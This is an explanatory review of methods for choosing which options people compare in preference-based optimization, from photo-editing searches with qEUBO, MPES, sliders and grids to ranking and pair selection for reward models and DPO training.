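Nguyen, Tay and colleagues (2020), in *Top-k Ranking Bayesian Optimization*, choose the set whose answer is expected to reveal most about which option is the best of all. They call the rule *multinomial predictive entropy search*, or MPES. It has the same form as the information-gain rule for robots:

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given which option is best).

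The robot rule counts information about any of the person's preferences, whereas MPES counts only information about which option is best.

The calculation runs as follows.

1. Pick a limited number of candidates for the best option. Nguyen and colleagues use 20. One way to find them is to take the peaks of randomly drawn utility curves.
2. Draw 1,000 plausible sets of utilities for the candidates and for the options in the proposed set.
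3. Group the draws by which candidate comes out best.
4. Within each group, average the probabilities of the person's possible answers.
5. Compare these averages with the overall average. The more the groups differ, the more an answer reveals about which candidate is best.

The system repeats this for many randomly chosen sets and shows the one with the highest score. Nguyen and colleagues score whole sets because earlier rules picked the first option without accounting for its correlation with the second.

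MPES and qEUBO can select different comparisons because MPES measures information in bits, while qEUBO measures utility. Suppose photos A and B are both excellent, and one is better than the other by 0.02, with equal odds as to which. Photo C has a 10% chance of beating both by at least 1.0 and is otherwise worse than either. If the person never makes mistakes, comparing A with B reveals 0.9 bits about which photo is best, and comparing A with C reveals 0.47 bits, so MPES would select A and B. However, qEUBO would select A and C, because that comparison would improve the recommendation by at least 0.10 on average, compared with 0.01 for A and B. With realistic noise, MPES would no longer favour comparing A with B either, because the person's answer would be a guess.

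MPES can also learn from answers that report no clear winner. Nguyen and colleagues add a threshold to the softmax model, so an option wins only if its noisy utility exceeds every other option's by at least that amount. Otherwise the person reports a tie. If two photos are equally good and the threshold equals the noise level, each wins 27% of the time and the remaining 46% of answers are ties. In tests with pairs, MPES did better than two other methods, even though it received these ties and they always received a definite winner.

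When people pick only the winner from K options, there are K possible answers. The number grows quickly when they rank the options. Ranking the top three of ten, for example, allows 720 answers, and the method has to calculate a probability for each. Nguyen and colleagues therefore mostly used small sets, with at most four options when people ranked more than the winner.

### Speed and performance

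Astudillo and colleagues timed all of these rules on six problems with four to seven settings.

| Rule | How it fills the set | Average time to choose a set |
|---|---|---|
| Batch expected improvement | Maximises the expected gain over the incumbent's estimate | 5.9–8.9 s |
| Thompson sampling | Takes the peak of a new random curve for each place | 6.4–9.5 s |
| qEUBO | Maximises the expected utility of the best option | 7.2–12.4 s |
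| MPES | Maximises information about which option is best | 12.7–24.8 s |

(Each range runs from the fastest problem to the slowest.)

People in the online study by Ou and colleagues took about 7 seconds to judge a pair of photos, so even the fastest rules would make users wait nearly as long as they take to answer. The wait matters less for options that need more thought, such as text summaries.

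With pairs, qEUBO had the lowest regret on every problem except car cab design, and Thompson sampling generally came third, behind batch expected improvement. qEUBO's lead was largest when the simulated person made few mistakes, as the noise bound would suggest, but it stayed ahead at the higher noise levels tested.

MPES did significantly worse than qEUBO here, although it had beaten both of its rivals on all five problems in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. Those rivals were older rules that choose one option at a time, and four of the five problems had only one to three settings. Twenty candidates for the best option cover one to three settings quite well but are spread thinly over seven. Nguyen and colleagues also ran each test only 10 times, compared with 50 or 100 times for qEUBO. Both teams found that their own rule worked best, and neither tested the rules on people during a live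 search. The evidence favours qEUBO, which is also faster, for simulated searches of moderate size.

Some newer methods replace only part of the set each time. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) compares each new option with the current winner. With five settings, its budget of 52 options allows at most 51 comparisons. Showing two new options each time would take 102 options for the same number of comparisons.

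### Looking further ahead

All the rules that value information calculate that value as if the next answer were the last, which can lead to poor choices of question when answers are noisy. In the near-copy example, one comparison had no value because neither answer would change the recommendation. Yet the near copy has about a one in three chance of being the better photo, and several clicks in its favour would be enough to replace the incumbent. A rule that looks one step ahead gives the first of those clicks no value, so it provides no reason to start collecting them.

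Planning further ahead takes a lot of computation because the system must prepare for every possible answer. With sets of four, a two-round plan contains five sets, the first set and one follow-up for each possible click. A five-round plan contains 341. Yu and colleagues write that even two-step planning is often intractable in ordinary Bayesian optimisation, but that it may bring significant benefits when very few evaluations are possible. A session of 20 clicks would be such a case. Nguyen and colleagues left a forward-planning version of MPES for future work, and Lin and colleagues avoided such methods because they can take several minutes to choose each question.

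Lin and colleagues studied the case where each option has several outcomes that take a long time to measure. Someone designing a car, for example, may care about both weight and crash safety. In their system, the person compares predicted outcomes instead of waiting for real tests. For each question, the system draws one plausible model of how designs lead to outcomes, then applies the pairwise form of qEUBO to the outcomes achievable under that model. In simulations with 10% errors, this did at least as well as the alternatives in the first round of questions. Applying the same rule to every conceivable combination of outcomes worked less well, because some questions were spent on combinations that no design could achieve.

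This method still assumes that the person combines all the outcomes into a single utility. If the person has several criteria and no fixed way to trade them off, as in the model of Benavoli and colleagues, a set may have no single best option, in which case qEUBO has no maximum utility to average.

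## How can options be made visibly different without wasting the person's effort?

Rules such as qEUBO avoid near copies, but they measure similarity by the settings rather than by what a person sees. A set can therefore count as varied under the surrogate model and still contain two photos that nobody could tell apart.

### Too alike or too far apart

A person choosing between photos that are too alike has to guess, so the click is close to random. When the photos are too different, one may be so much better than the rest that the choice is predictable, or all of them may be bad. Someone editing a holiday picture can probably say whether a bright green version is worse than a nearly black one, but their answer is about settings that the search is about to leave.

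Extreme options are common early in a search. In *Sequential Line Search for Efficient Visual Design Optimization by Crowds*, Koyama, Sato and colleagues (2017) simulated searches that showed two or four options per round. These searches often made no progress for several rounds. They attribute this to uncertainty being greatest at the edges of the range, which leads the acquisition rule to keep choosing options there. In the photo editor, these would be the black, washed-out and garish versions.

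One remedy is to ask the person in advance which ranges are worth considering. In *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*, Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2026) ask this of physicists who compare pairs of possible laser experiments. Drawing pairs at random from the whole range was impractical because it gave the experts too many to judge. In one example, an expert limits one setting to between 0.1 and 0.7 and another to between 0.5 and 0.9, which leaves 24% of the whole range. If only that part is promising, a pair drawn at random from the whole range has about a 6% chance of containing two promising options.

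The limits apply only to the comparisons, so the system can still propose an experiment outside those limits. This matters because the expert may be wrong about where the best option lies.

### Distance in settings and difference in appearance

The simplest way to make photos differ is to require a minimum distance between their settings, but equal distances can produce very unequal visible changes. Moving the saturation slider from one end to the other changes nothing in a black-and-white photo, while a small change in brightness can ruin a photo of snow. The size of a noticeable change also depends on the starting point. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber found that the smallest difference in weight people can feel is roughly proportional to the weight itself. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 could just tell 200 grams from about 204.

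A system can instead compare the finished images. Koyama and colleagues used CIEDE2000, a formula that estimates how different two colours look to people, and averaged the estimates over all the pixels. When they ran three searches on the same photo from different random starting points, the three versions became similar in both settings and colours within four or five rounds.

The two measures agreed in that test, but a colour formula can overrate a change that is hard to notice, such as shifting a picture of thin stripes sideways by one stripe, which changes every pixel. It can also underrate an obvious change, such as turning a smile into a frown, which changes few pixels. LPIPS, the neural-network measure used to evaluate MultiBO, is meant to come closer to human judgement. With any such measure, the system has to make each image before deciding whether to show it, which is quick in a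 photo editor but slow with an image generator.

Options can also look very different but have the same utility. A person may like a warm photo and a cool one equally, for example, and making the photos even more different would not necessarily give them a preference.

### How MultiBO builds a set

MultiBO, the image-generation system by Rajagopalan and colleagues, needs a varied set of K images in each round. Its settings are numbers that control how it shifts, stretches and bends the image generator's internal features. Choosing K images jointly takes a lot of computation, so MultiBO searches for only one promising image and derives the set from it.

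1. **Find one promising point.** The system finds the point x_new with the highest expected improvement over the incumbent, x_best.
2. **Place K points between them.** Each point is x_best + t_i·(x_new − x_best), where t_i lies between 0 and 1.
3. **Find the directions that matter.** The system calculates the slope g of the estimated utility at H points near the incumbent and averages their products in a matrix, C = (1/H)·Σ g·gᵀ. The eigenvectors of C are directions u_j, and each eigenvalue m_j is the average squared slope along its direction. The system sorts the directions by m_j and keeps those before the largest proportional drop.
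4. **Perturb the points.** The system moves each point by r·Σ_j a_ij·√m_j·u_j, where r is an overall step size and each a_ij is a number between −1 and 1. Points therefore move furthest in the directions where estimated utility changes most. If a point leaves the allowed range, the system moves it back.

Suppose a photo editor with two settings, temperature and brightness, used this rule to show four photos. The incumbent is at (0.40, 0.50) and the promising point at (0.80, 0.60). The slopes at two nearby points are (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), so the average squared slope is 1 for temperature and 0.04 for brightness. The rule keeps only temperature. With r = 0.1, it might produce this set:

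| Photo | Point on the line | a | Photo shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.50 | −0.5 | 0.35, 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.53, 0.53 | 0.8 | 0.61, 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67, 0.57 | −0.9 | 0.58, 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.83, 0.60 |

Neighbouring points on the line were 0.14 apart, but the perturbations left photos 2 and 3 only 0.05 apart. This can happen because the rule sets no minimum distance. The rule also perturbs the incumbent, so the set doesn't include the exact incumbent.

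Rajagopalan and colleagues write that the perturbations keep the images varied even when the incumbent and the promising point are close together. This is doubtful near a peak, where the estimated utility is almost flat and the formula therefore gives small perturbations. If the slopes in the example were a tenth as steep, no perturbation could exceed 0.01. If the promising point were also only 0.05 from the incumbent, all four photos would lie within 0.07 of one another unless the step size r increased to compensate. This could be one reason some MultiBO searches stalled.

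The rule also measures slopes in estimated utility, although the paper describes the chosen directions as the most visually significant. If the person likes warm and cool photos equally, estimated utility is flat along temperature, so the rule would hardly vary temperature even if it were the most visible setting.

The paper's experiments vary the number of images, the parts of the image generator that the system alters, and the stage at which it alters them. None of them replaces the rule with an alternative, such as choosing images at random or by Thompson sampling, so we cannot tell how much the rule contributed to MultiBO's good results with four images or its poor results with ten. Rejecting any image too similar to one already in the set would be a simple addition.

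### Scoring variety with a determinant

A *determinantal point process* is a way of drawing sets at random so that similar items rarely appear together. It gives every option a quality and every pair of options a similarity. For two options with qualities a and b and similarity s, these go into a 2-by-2 matrix:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Option 1** | a² | a·b·s |
| **Option 2** | a·b·s | b² |

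The determinant of a 2-by-2 matrix is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other, which here gives

a²b² − (a·b·s)² = a²b²(1 − s²).

The probability of drawing a set is proportional to its determinant. Two identical options have a similarity of 1 and a determinant of zero, so they never appear together. The table shows four possible partners for a photo with a quality of 1.

| Partner | Quality | Similarity | Determinant |
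|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.17 |
| Different and fairly good | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| Completely different and fairly good | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Completely different and bad | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The determinant penalises near copies heavily but increases little once options are already fairly different. For two options with similarity s, reducing s from 0.9 to 0.2 raises 1 − s² from 0.19 to 0.96, while reducing it further to zero adds only 0.04. If the quality scores are reasonable, this helps to avoid both sets of near copies and sets that include poor options just because they are different. The same method applies to larger sets, with a larger matrix.

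In robot learning, a question is often a choice between two ways for the robot to move. Bıyık, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, use the method to choose a batch of questions at once, measuring each question's quality by how informative its answer should be. Finding the batch with the highest determinant is computationally hard, so they developed approximations with guarantees. They found that adding one question at a time also worked well, although its guarantee is weaker.

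A varied batch of questions can still contain choice sets whose options look alike. Suppose a batch contains three pairs of photos, one varying in temperature, one in brightness and one in contrast. Each pair could still contain two photos that nobody can tell apart. Conversely, a batch with little variety could compare warm and cool photos three times, with an obvious difference each time. The person also never compares options from different questions, so results from varied batches are weak evidence about how varied a set of four photos should be.

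A designer could apply the same determinant to the photos within a set. Similarity should be based on how the photos look, and quality on their estimated utility or chance of winning. qEUBO spreads options out without such scores, but the determinant makes it easier to include a measure of appearance.

### Options along a line

Arranging options in order can make similar options useful. The slider method that Koyama and colleagues introduced in 2017 puts the incumbent at one end and the point with the highest expected improvement at the other. Moving the slider changes the photo gradually from one to the other, so the person can stop partway if the far end is too extreme. In the simulations, the slider avoided the long stretches without progress because a line to the edge of the range also crosses the more promising middle.

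The slider must cover a distance of at least 0.25 in the settings, so that the person is not adjusting something that hardly changes. The system can also extend the slider by a quarter, since people may be reluctant to choose an endpoint.

Koyama and colleagues tested the method with paid online workers, who tried to match a photo to a reference image. They ran three 20-round searches each with the slider, sets of two photos and sets of four photos. The slider searches got closer to the reference, as measured by CIEDE2000 colour difference. Slider tasks took longer, but less than twice as long, and they judged that the slider searches progressed more than twice as fast per round. This favours the slider even after counting the extra time, although three searches per method is few.

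The workers' answers also gave a test of whether the options differed enough. Each worker did every task twice, with the ends of the slider reversed the second time. The system discarded both answers if they were more than a quarter of the slider's length apart. It then took the median position from at least five workers and treated wide disagreement as a sign that no position was clearly best. If their positions had a standard deviation of 0.2, the noise level λ rose from 0.01 to 0.074, so the answer counted for less. A system with a single user could occasionally repeat a question to check whether the options differ enough.

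Koyama and Goto's design tool makes distant suggestions less wasteful by letting the designer use part of one. Each of the three suggestions has a slider that blends it with the current design, so a designer who finds a suggestion too warm can use 30% of it. Koyama and Goto chose three as a compromise, because more suggestions would raise the chance of including a good one but could overwhelm the designer.

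### Options on a grid

Koyama, Sato and Goto (2020) extended the search from a line to a plane in *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization*. The incumbent is at the centre of the plane, and the point with the highest expected improvement is at one corner. The system then chooses a second direction, at right angles to the line between these points, to maximise the average expected improvement over the plane.

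The screen shows 25 photos from this plane in a 5-by-5 grid. When the person clicks one, the grid zooms in on the area around it, halving the distance between neighbouring photos. The fourth click selects the final photo, and the system records that the person prefers it to the photos at the centre and four corners of the plane.

The plane is flat, so each step to the right changes the settings by the same amount, as does each step up. Koyama and colleagues expect this to help people see how the photos vary. If photos become too warm towards the right, the person can ignore the right-hand columns without examining each photo. Neighbouring photos may look alike, but confusing them does little harm because the person only needs to find the right area before zooming in.

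Six people tried the method on photos with 12 settings. Each completed 15 plane searches for each of two photos and pressed a button when satisfied. They averaged 14.8 seconds per plane search. Each search showed about 73 different photos, some in more than one grid, so they spent about 0.2 seconds per photo. People in the online study by Ou and colleagues spent 3.4 seconds per photo when choosing between two. The tasks were different, but 0.2 seconds is too short to examine every photo closely, so people must have skipped or skimmed most of them.

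Participants were satisfied at some point in 11 of the 12 tasks, after an average of 5.36 plane searches, or about 80 seconds and 21 clicks. Their average agreement was 5.83 out of 7 that they could find satisfactory results and 6.50 that the grid gave them inspiration. One participant said they ended up choosing by criteria they did not have at the start. This is encouraging for exploration, but it conflicts with the model's assumption of a fixed utility.

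In simulations with 5 to 20 settings, plane search made significantly faster progress per round than the slider, even when the system chose the planes at random. Well-chosen planes became significantly better than random ones only after 1 to 10 rounds, depending on the problem. So early on, searching a larger area mattered more than choosing the area carefully. However, the comparison counted each plane search as one round, and a plane search takes four clicks. The simulated user also always found the best point on the plane.

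Neither study isolates the effect of order. The slider and the grid both offer many more options than a set of two or four, and nobody compared an ordered grid with the same photos shuffled. The grid's fixed layout could also introduce bias, since the incumbent is always in the centre. In the crowd study, the slider started at a random position to reduce a similar bias.

The approach also depends on people being able to take in the options at a glance. For human body shapes, where small details matter, 25 images were too small to compare on a 13-inch screen, so Koyama and colleagues used nine. They warn that the grid may not work for sounds. Adding a third dimension might speed up the search further, but they expect that exploring it by trial and error would be tedious. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025) keeps the two-dimensional grid for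 its searches.

### Differences too small to matter

Late in a search, the best remaining options may be so similar that no arrangement would help. A system can then let the person report a tie and learn from it. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* does this for pairs with a just-noticeable difference, γ. Let Δ be the utility of the new option minus that of the previous one. The probabilities are

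P(new option wins) = Φ((Δ − γ)/(√2σ))

P(previous option wins) = Φ((−Δ − γ)/(√2σ)),

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. With γ at 0 this is the ordinary probit model. Suppose γ is 0.1 and the noise in the comparison, √2σ, is 0.05.

| Difference in utility, Δ | New option wins | Tie | Previous option wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 95% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

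If the system already predicts that the utility difference Δ between options is 0 or 0.3, it can also predict the person's answer, so asking adds little information. Near the threshold, around 0.1, a small change in Δ changes the likely answer, so the response helps to estimate Δ. The acquisition rule selects the comparison expected to reveal most about the highest utility available, and therefore favours differences close to the threshold.

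Despite its name, the threshold applies to utility, not appearance. The paper's examples of ties include an avocado toast that is better spiced but less crusty than another. The difference is easy to taste, but the advantages cancel out. A tie therefore doesn't show whether a system should make the next options more different or move on to another part of the range.

The system estimates the threshold γ from the person's answers. In simulations with a true threshold of 0.04, it had lower average regret than EUBO, the rule for choosing pairs that Lin and colleagues introduced in 2022, on all seven test functions after 30 rounds. The table shows the three functions described in the paper as most like real preferences, with the share of random pairs expected to tie.

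| Function | Expected ties | EUBO | Same system, γ fixed at 0 | Estimated γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 21% | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Six-Hump | 34% | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Bohachevsky | 11% | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

The version with γ fixed at zero did about as well as EUBO, so the improvement came mainly from modelling ties. However, results varied considerably between runs, with standard deviations on Branin of 0.017 for the system with an estimated threshold and 0.032 for EUBO. The simulated user also followed exactly the model that the new system assumes, which favours that system over its rivals.

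When the simulated user never reported ties, EUBO had the lowest regret. Modelling ties began to help when about 10% of random pairs would tie. Up to a point, the new system did better with ties than without them. This is plausible because a third possible answer raises the maximum information per answer from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. But on one function, when 94% of random pairs tied, the search became practically impossible.

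A threshold could also limit wasted effort in a grid. Koyama and colleagues suggest using the just-noticeable difference to decide how many times to zoom, instead of always requiring four clicks. This threshold would need to be based on appearance, since it is meant to avoid showing photos that look the same.

### Reusing options

*Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* compares each new option with the one before it, so each comparison requires making one new option instead of two. If making an option takes p units of effort and judging a comparison takes c, each comparison takes p + c units instead of 2p + c. With p and c both equal to 1, a budget of 100 units allows 50 comparisons instead of 33.

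In simulations on the Branin test function with a fixed budget, the advantage of reusing the previous option grew roughly in proportion to how much of the budget making an option used relative to judging one. Even when only judging used up the budget, reusing the previous option did only slightly worse than showing two new ones.

However, the previous option may be a poor one, in which case the next comparison may have an obvious winner. In the trial with meat substitutes, the operators had to compare each new sample with the previous one, because they had to judge samples warm and only the latest was still warm enough. The system chose temperature, water feed and screw speed for each new sample. Each operator reported between two and four ties in 30 rounds, and the estimated thresholds were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05.

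For one operator, the model found two separate regions with good settings but predicted that the operator would notice a difference between them. The operator confirmed that the samples differed, which suggests that the estimated threshold reflected what the operator could perceive.

Photos don't degrade, so a photo-editing system can show any earlier version again. If an image generator takes five seconds per photo and makes them one at a time, a set with one new photo and three earlier ones takes five seconds to prepare instead of the 20 needed for four new ones. The system can choose earlier photos that look different from the new one but have similar estimated utility. It already has these images, so it can check how they look without generating more. However, each round then tests only one new photo, which suits the end of a search better than the beginning.

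## How many outputs should people compare when they train a reward model?

The methods so far search for one person's favourite and learn little about the other options. A *reward model* is a neural network trained on the same kind of answers for a broader purpose. It takes a prompt and an output, such as a question and a chatbot's reply, and returns a score for how much people would like the output. Developers then train a language model to produce outputs that score highly, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

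The score, or reward, takes the place of the latent utility, but each prompt has its own options, so there is no overall best option to find and no incumbent to show again. A good reward model ranks outputs as people would, including for prompts that nobody has labelled. It must also score bad outputs correctly, because the language model will learn to produce anything that the reward model overrates.

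The answers also come from many people, who may disagree. If 70% of labellers prefer output A to output B, the logistic formula with λ = 1 gives A a reward 0.85 higher than B's. The difference is the same whether every labeller was slightly unsure or 30% of them firmly preferred B.

### From the best of four to a ranking of nine

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, had labellers pick the best of four outputs. When the researchers did the task themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks.

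*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote and labelled the data, and the reward model learned from 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine outputs. K outputs form K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of four gives 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36. Ouyang and colleagues chose this range to collect comparisons faster, and do not claim it is the most accurate.

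Their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all disagreement came from independent mistakes, each labeller would be wrong about 16% of the time, and a choice between two outputs would carry 0.36 bits. The same reasoning gives a 24% error rate and 0.83 bits for the earlier picks from four. That is 0.18 bits per output read for pairs and 0.21 for sets of four. The tasks and people differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that larger sets save little reading if labellers only name the winner; rankings give more information for the same amount of reading.

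### Why 36 pairs are not 36 separate answers

If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, the pair A and C adds no new information. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs but can carry at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 separate comparisons could. All 36 pairs also share one prompt, one labeller and the same nine texts.

Ouyang and colleagues found that this overlap caused trouble in training. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, each output from a set of nine could appear in eight separate updates to the reward model. After a single pass through the data, the model had overfitted, meaning that it had learned details of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one update and averaging the loss:

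loss = −[2/(K(K−1))] · Σ log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

Here r is the reward, σ is the logistic function, and the sum runs over all the pairs in the ranking. This also takes less computation, because the model processes each output once and reuses its score in every pair. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that averaging stops prompts with more outputs from dominating. Without averaging, a prompt with nine outputs would count six times as much as one with four.

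In a separate test, reward models predicted the preferences of the labellers who had trained them 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but a reward model may be able to exceed that rate. If all disagreements were mistakes, a perfect model would match an individual labeller about 84% of the time, so better data could still help.

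### Fitting the whole ranking

Splitting a ranking into pairs treats it as a series of independent answers. The alternative treats it as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best of K outputs, then the best of the rest, and so on. The probability of the ranking is then the product of the softmax probabilities of those choices.

Suppose outputs A, B and C have exponentiated rewards of 4, 2 and 1. If a person picks the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two, the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 4/7 × 2/3 = 0.38. Multiplying the three pairwise probabilities instead gives 2/3 × 4/5 × 2/3 = 0.36. The pairwise calculation assigns 18% of the probability to circular answers, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which can't occur in a ranking.

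In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that both methods converge on the true rewards as rankings accumulate. The proof assumes that labellers follow the softmax model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. With enough data, fitting the whole ranking gives more precise estimates. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, its errors were smaller for sets of four, and its advantage was larger for sets of nine.

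This result supports using whole rankings once labellers have produced them, but doesn't show how long a ranking should be. The labellers were simulated, so the result doesn't account for ranking nine outputs being more tiring than ranking four. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation that people compare no more than seven items, and InstructGPT's longest rankings exceed that limit.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends rankings partly because ranking five outputs is faster than labelling all ten pairs. That is probably true, but labelling all ten is unnecessary because earlier answers often settle later ones. If the answers are consistent, seven well-chosen comparisons are always enough to sort five outputs. The guide also states that rankings teach the reward model an absolute scale of reward, but they can't under the softmax model it uses, in which only differences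 in reward matter.

For image generators, *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) makes a stronger argument against training on isolated pairs. A fairly good image may lose one noisy comparison, and training on that pair makes the generator less likely to produce similar images. The proposed method compares each image's score with the scores of the whole set. But the scores come from a reward model, so the method works only as well as that model does.

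### How long the reading takes

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed people comparing two long answers to a difficult question about a document. Comparisons took 419 seconds on average, about 60 times as long as a choice between two photos in the online study by Ou and colleagues.

If the time grew in proportion to the number of answers, ranking four would take 14 minutes and ranking nine would take 31. The real times could be lower, because labellers read the question and document only once, or higher, because they may have to reread answers they have partly forgotten. In the online study, people took less than twice as long to rank four short news summaries as to choose between two.

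A labeller who ranks more outputs per prompt has less time for other prompts. The table shows what a labeller could provide by reading 36 outputs.

| Outputs per prompt | Prompts covered | Pairs | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 18 bits |
| 4 | 9 | 54 | 41 bits |
| 9 | 4 | 144 | 74 bits |

Ranking nine outputs at a time gives the most information, but only about four prompts, and a reward model has to work on thousands of others. Ranking four seems a reasonable compromise, since it covers half as many prompts as comparing pairs but gives more than twice the information. This is a judgement, because none of these studies varied the number of outputs while keeping labelling time fixed and then measured the reward model's accuracy.

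Labellers can also give more information about outputs they have already read. Choosing the better answer and marking the passages they liked and disliked took them 455 seconds, only 9% longer than choosing alone. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer. A language model then revised these passages one at a time, and each revision formed a pair with the version before it, so each comparison task could produce about ten pairs instead of one.

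CH-Wang and colleagues used the pairs for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) and similar methods, which train the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In 263 comparisons by people, the model trained on revisions had an Elo score of 1634, and the one trained on ordinary pairs had 1465. This 169-point gap corresponds to winning about 73% of the time, although its 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points. A model trained on only as many revision pairs as there were ordinary pairs still scored 1620, so the advantage did not come mainly from having more pairs.

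### Closely matched or clearly different?

Comparisons between excellent outputs seem to be a poor use of labels for training, although someone looking for the best photo eventually has to make them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a pool of 30 language models, each of which answered every prompt. The system estimated each answer's reward and how uncertain that estimate was, selected two answers for labelling, and updated its estimates from the labels.

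They compared ways of choosing the two answers. For each method, they trained a reward model and, separately, a model with DPO, then tested both on standard benchmarks.

| How the system chose the pair | Gain with DPO | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two likely winners (double Thompson sampling) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
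| Best and worst of all 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| A large and a small model from one family | **0.137** | 0.100 |
| A likely winner and a likely loser | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | **0.339** |

(Gains are over starting scores of 0.506 for DPO and 0.290 for the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 and 0.02 respectively as noise.)

Pairs of answers with a clear gap in quality were more useful for training than close matches. Double Thompson sampling found good answers, but it often paired two strong ones and did worse than random selection on both tests. Choosing the best and worst answers worked well, but the judge had to score all 30 answers, while most other methods needed scores for only two.

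The reward model also needed variety. Always pairing the same large and small models gave the best result with DPO but by far the worst reward model. Random pairs did poorly with DPO but were fairly good for the reward model. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs beat 60,000 random ones, while reward models needed about 40,000 such pairs to match training on a full dataset without active selection.

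These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that a predictable answer carries little information. One explanation is that a labelled pair is also a training example. Even if the system can already predict that the better answer will win, the model can still learn from the pair what to do and what to avoid. The experiment used an AI judge for every label, so we can't tell from it how much extra time people would spend on close matches, or how often they would disagree about them.

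Pairing answers with a somewhat smaller gap in quality can work better than pairing the best answer with the worst. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) drew 200 answers per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and selected answers at seven points from the lowest score to the highest. They trained models with DPO on each of the 21 possible pairings. For one 8-billion-parameter model, pairing answers two standard deviations above and below the mean score gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% against a reference model. Pairing the best answer with the worst gave a win rate about 3 percentage points lower, and pairing answers one and two standard deviations above the mean gave only 34.6%.

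Xiao and colleagues suspect that the answers in the most extreme pairs are so easy to tell apart that the model overfits. They recommend pairing the best of all the answers with the worst of five random ones, so that the rejected answer is bad but not the worst available. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for an answer that scores two standard deviations below the mean, although for normally distributed scores it averages only 1.2 below.

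A clear gap also isn't enough if both answers are poor. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows mathematically that DPO has no direct signal to make excellent answers more likely if the data contain none.

Comparing outputs of similar quality may be more useful for ranking a fixed list. For small labelling budgets, *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) recommends a method based on Swiss tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar records. With an almost unlimited budget, a method that combines the results of many more comparisons gave better rankings than random pairs did.

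### Outputs that differ in values

Two answers can be equally well written and still appeal to different people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the values they preferred varied far more than the values expressed by 21 language models. If every answer to a question about grief is secular, labellers who would prefer a religious one can't show that preference by choosing among them.

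Most datasets use answers that a model generates independently of one another. Only 15% of sets of four such answers included at least one that reflected traditional values. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. Like a determinantal point process, this method is meant to produce a diverse set, but it needs no formula for similarity.

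They then trained models to favour particular values. The trained models beat the originals roughly 70% to 90% of the time when one model had written the training answers together, but only about as often as chance when the answers were written independently, even by 21 different models. An AI judge chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so this experiment shows that training needs varied answers but doesn't show that people judge varied sets more reliably.

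Zhang and colleagues then used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, in which 3,603 people made 233,319 choices, each among four answers. At the start of a conversation, three of the four answers were deliberately varied and the fourth was the model's ordinary answer. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, which helps separate real disagreement from mistakes.

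### Clips of simulated robots

People who train a robot or a simulated agent often compare short clips of its behaviour. The clips tend to look alike, because a single *policy*, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, keeps repeating whatever the current reward model scores highly. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, train three policies at once and compare clips from all of them. One policy, the anchor, maximises only the learned reward. In each state s, the other two maximise

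learned reward + λ·log q(i | s),

where q(i | s) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that state s came from policy i, and λ here sets the size of the bonus. A policy therefore gains by visiting states that distinguish it from the others. It receives the bonus only while its total learned reward is at least 90% of the anchor's, so it can't stand out merely by performing badly.

The experiments used a simulated teacher instead of people. It preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and answered at random if the two rewards were too close. When the teacher made no mistakes, PB² and the strongest single-policy method did about equally well on simulated walking and similar tasks. When the teacher guessed between clips whose rewards were within 10% of each other, PB² scored about 750 on one walking task and the single-policy method about 400.

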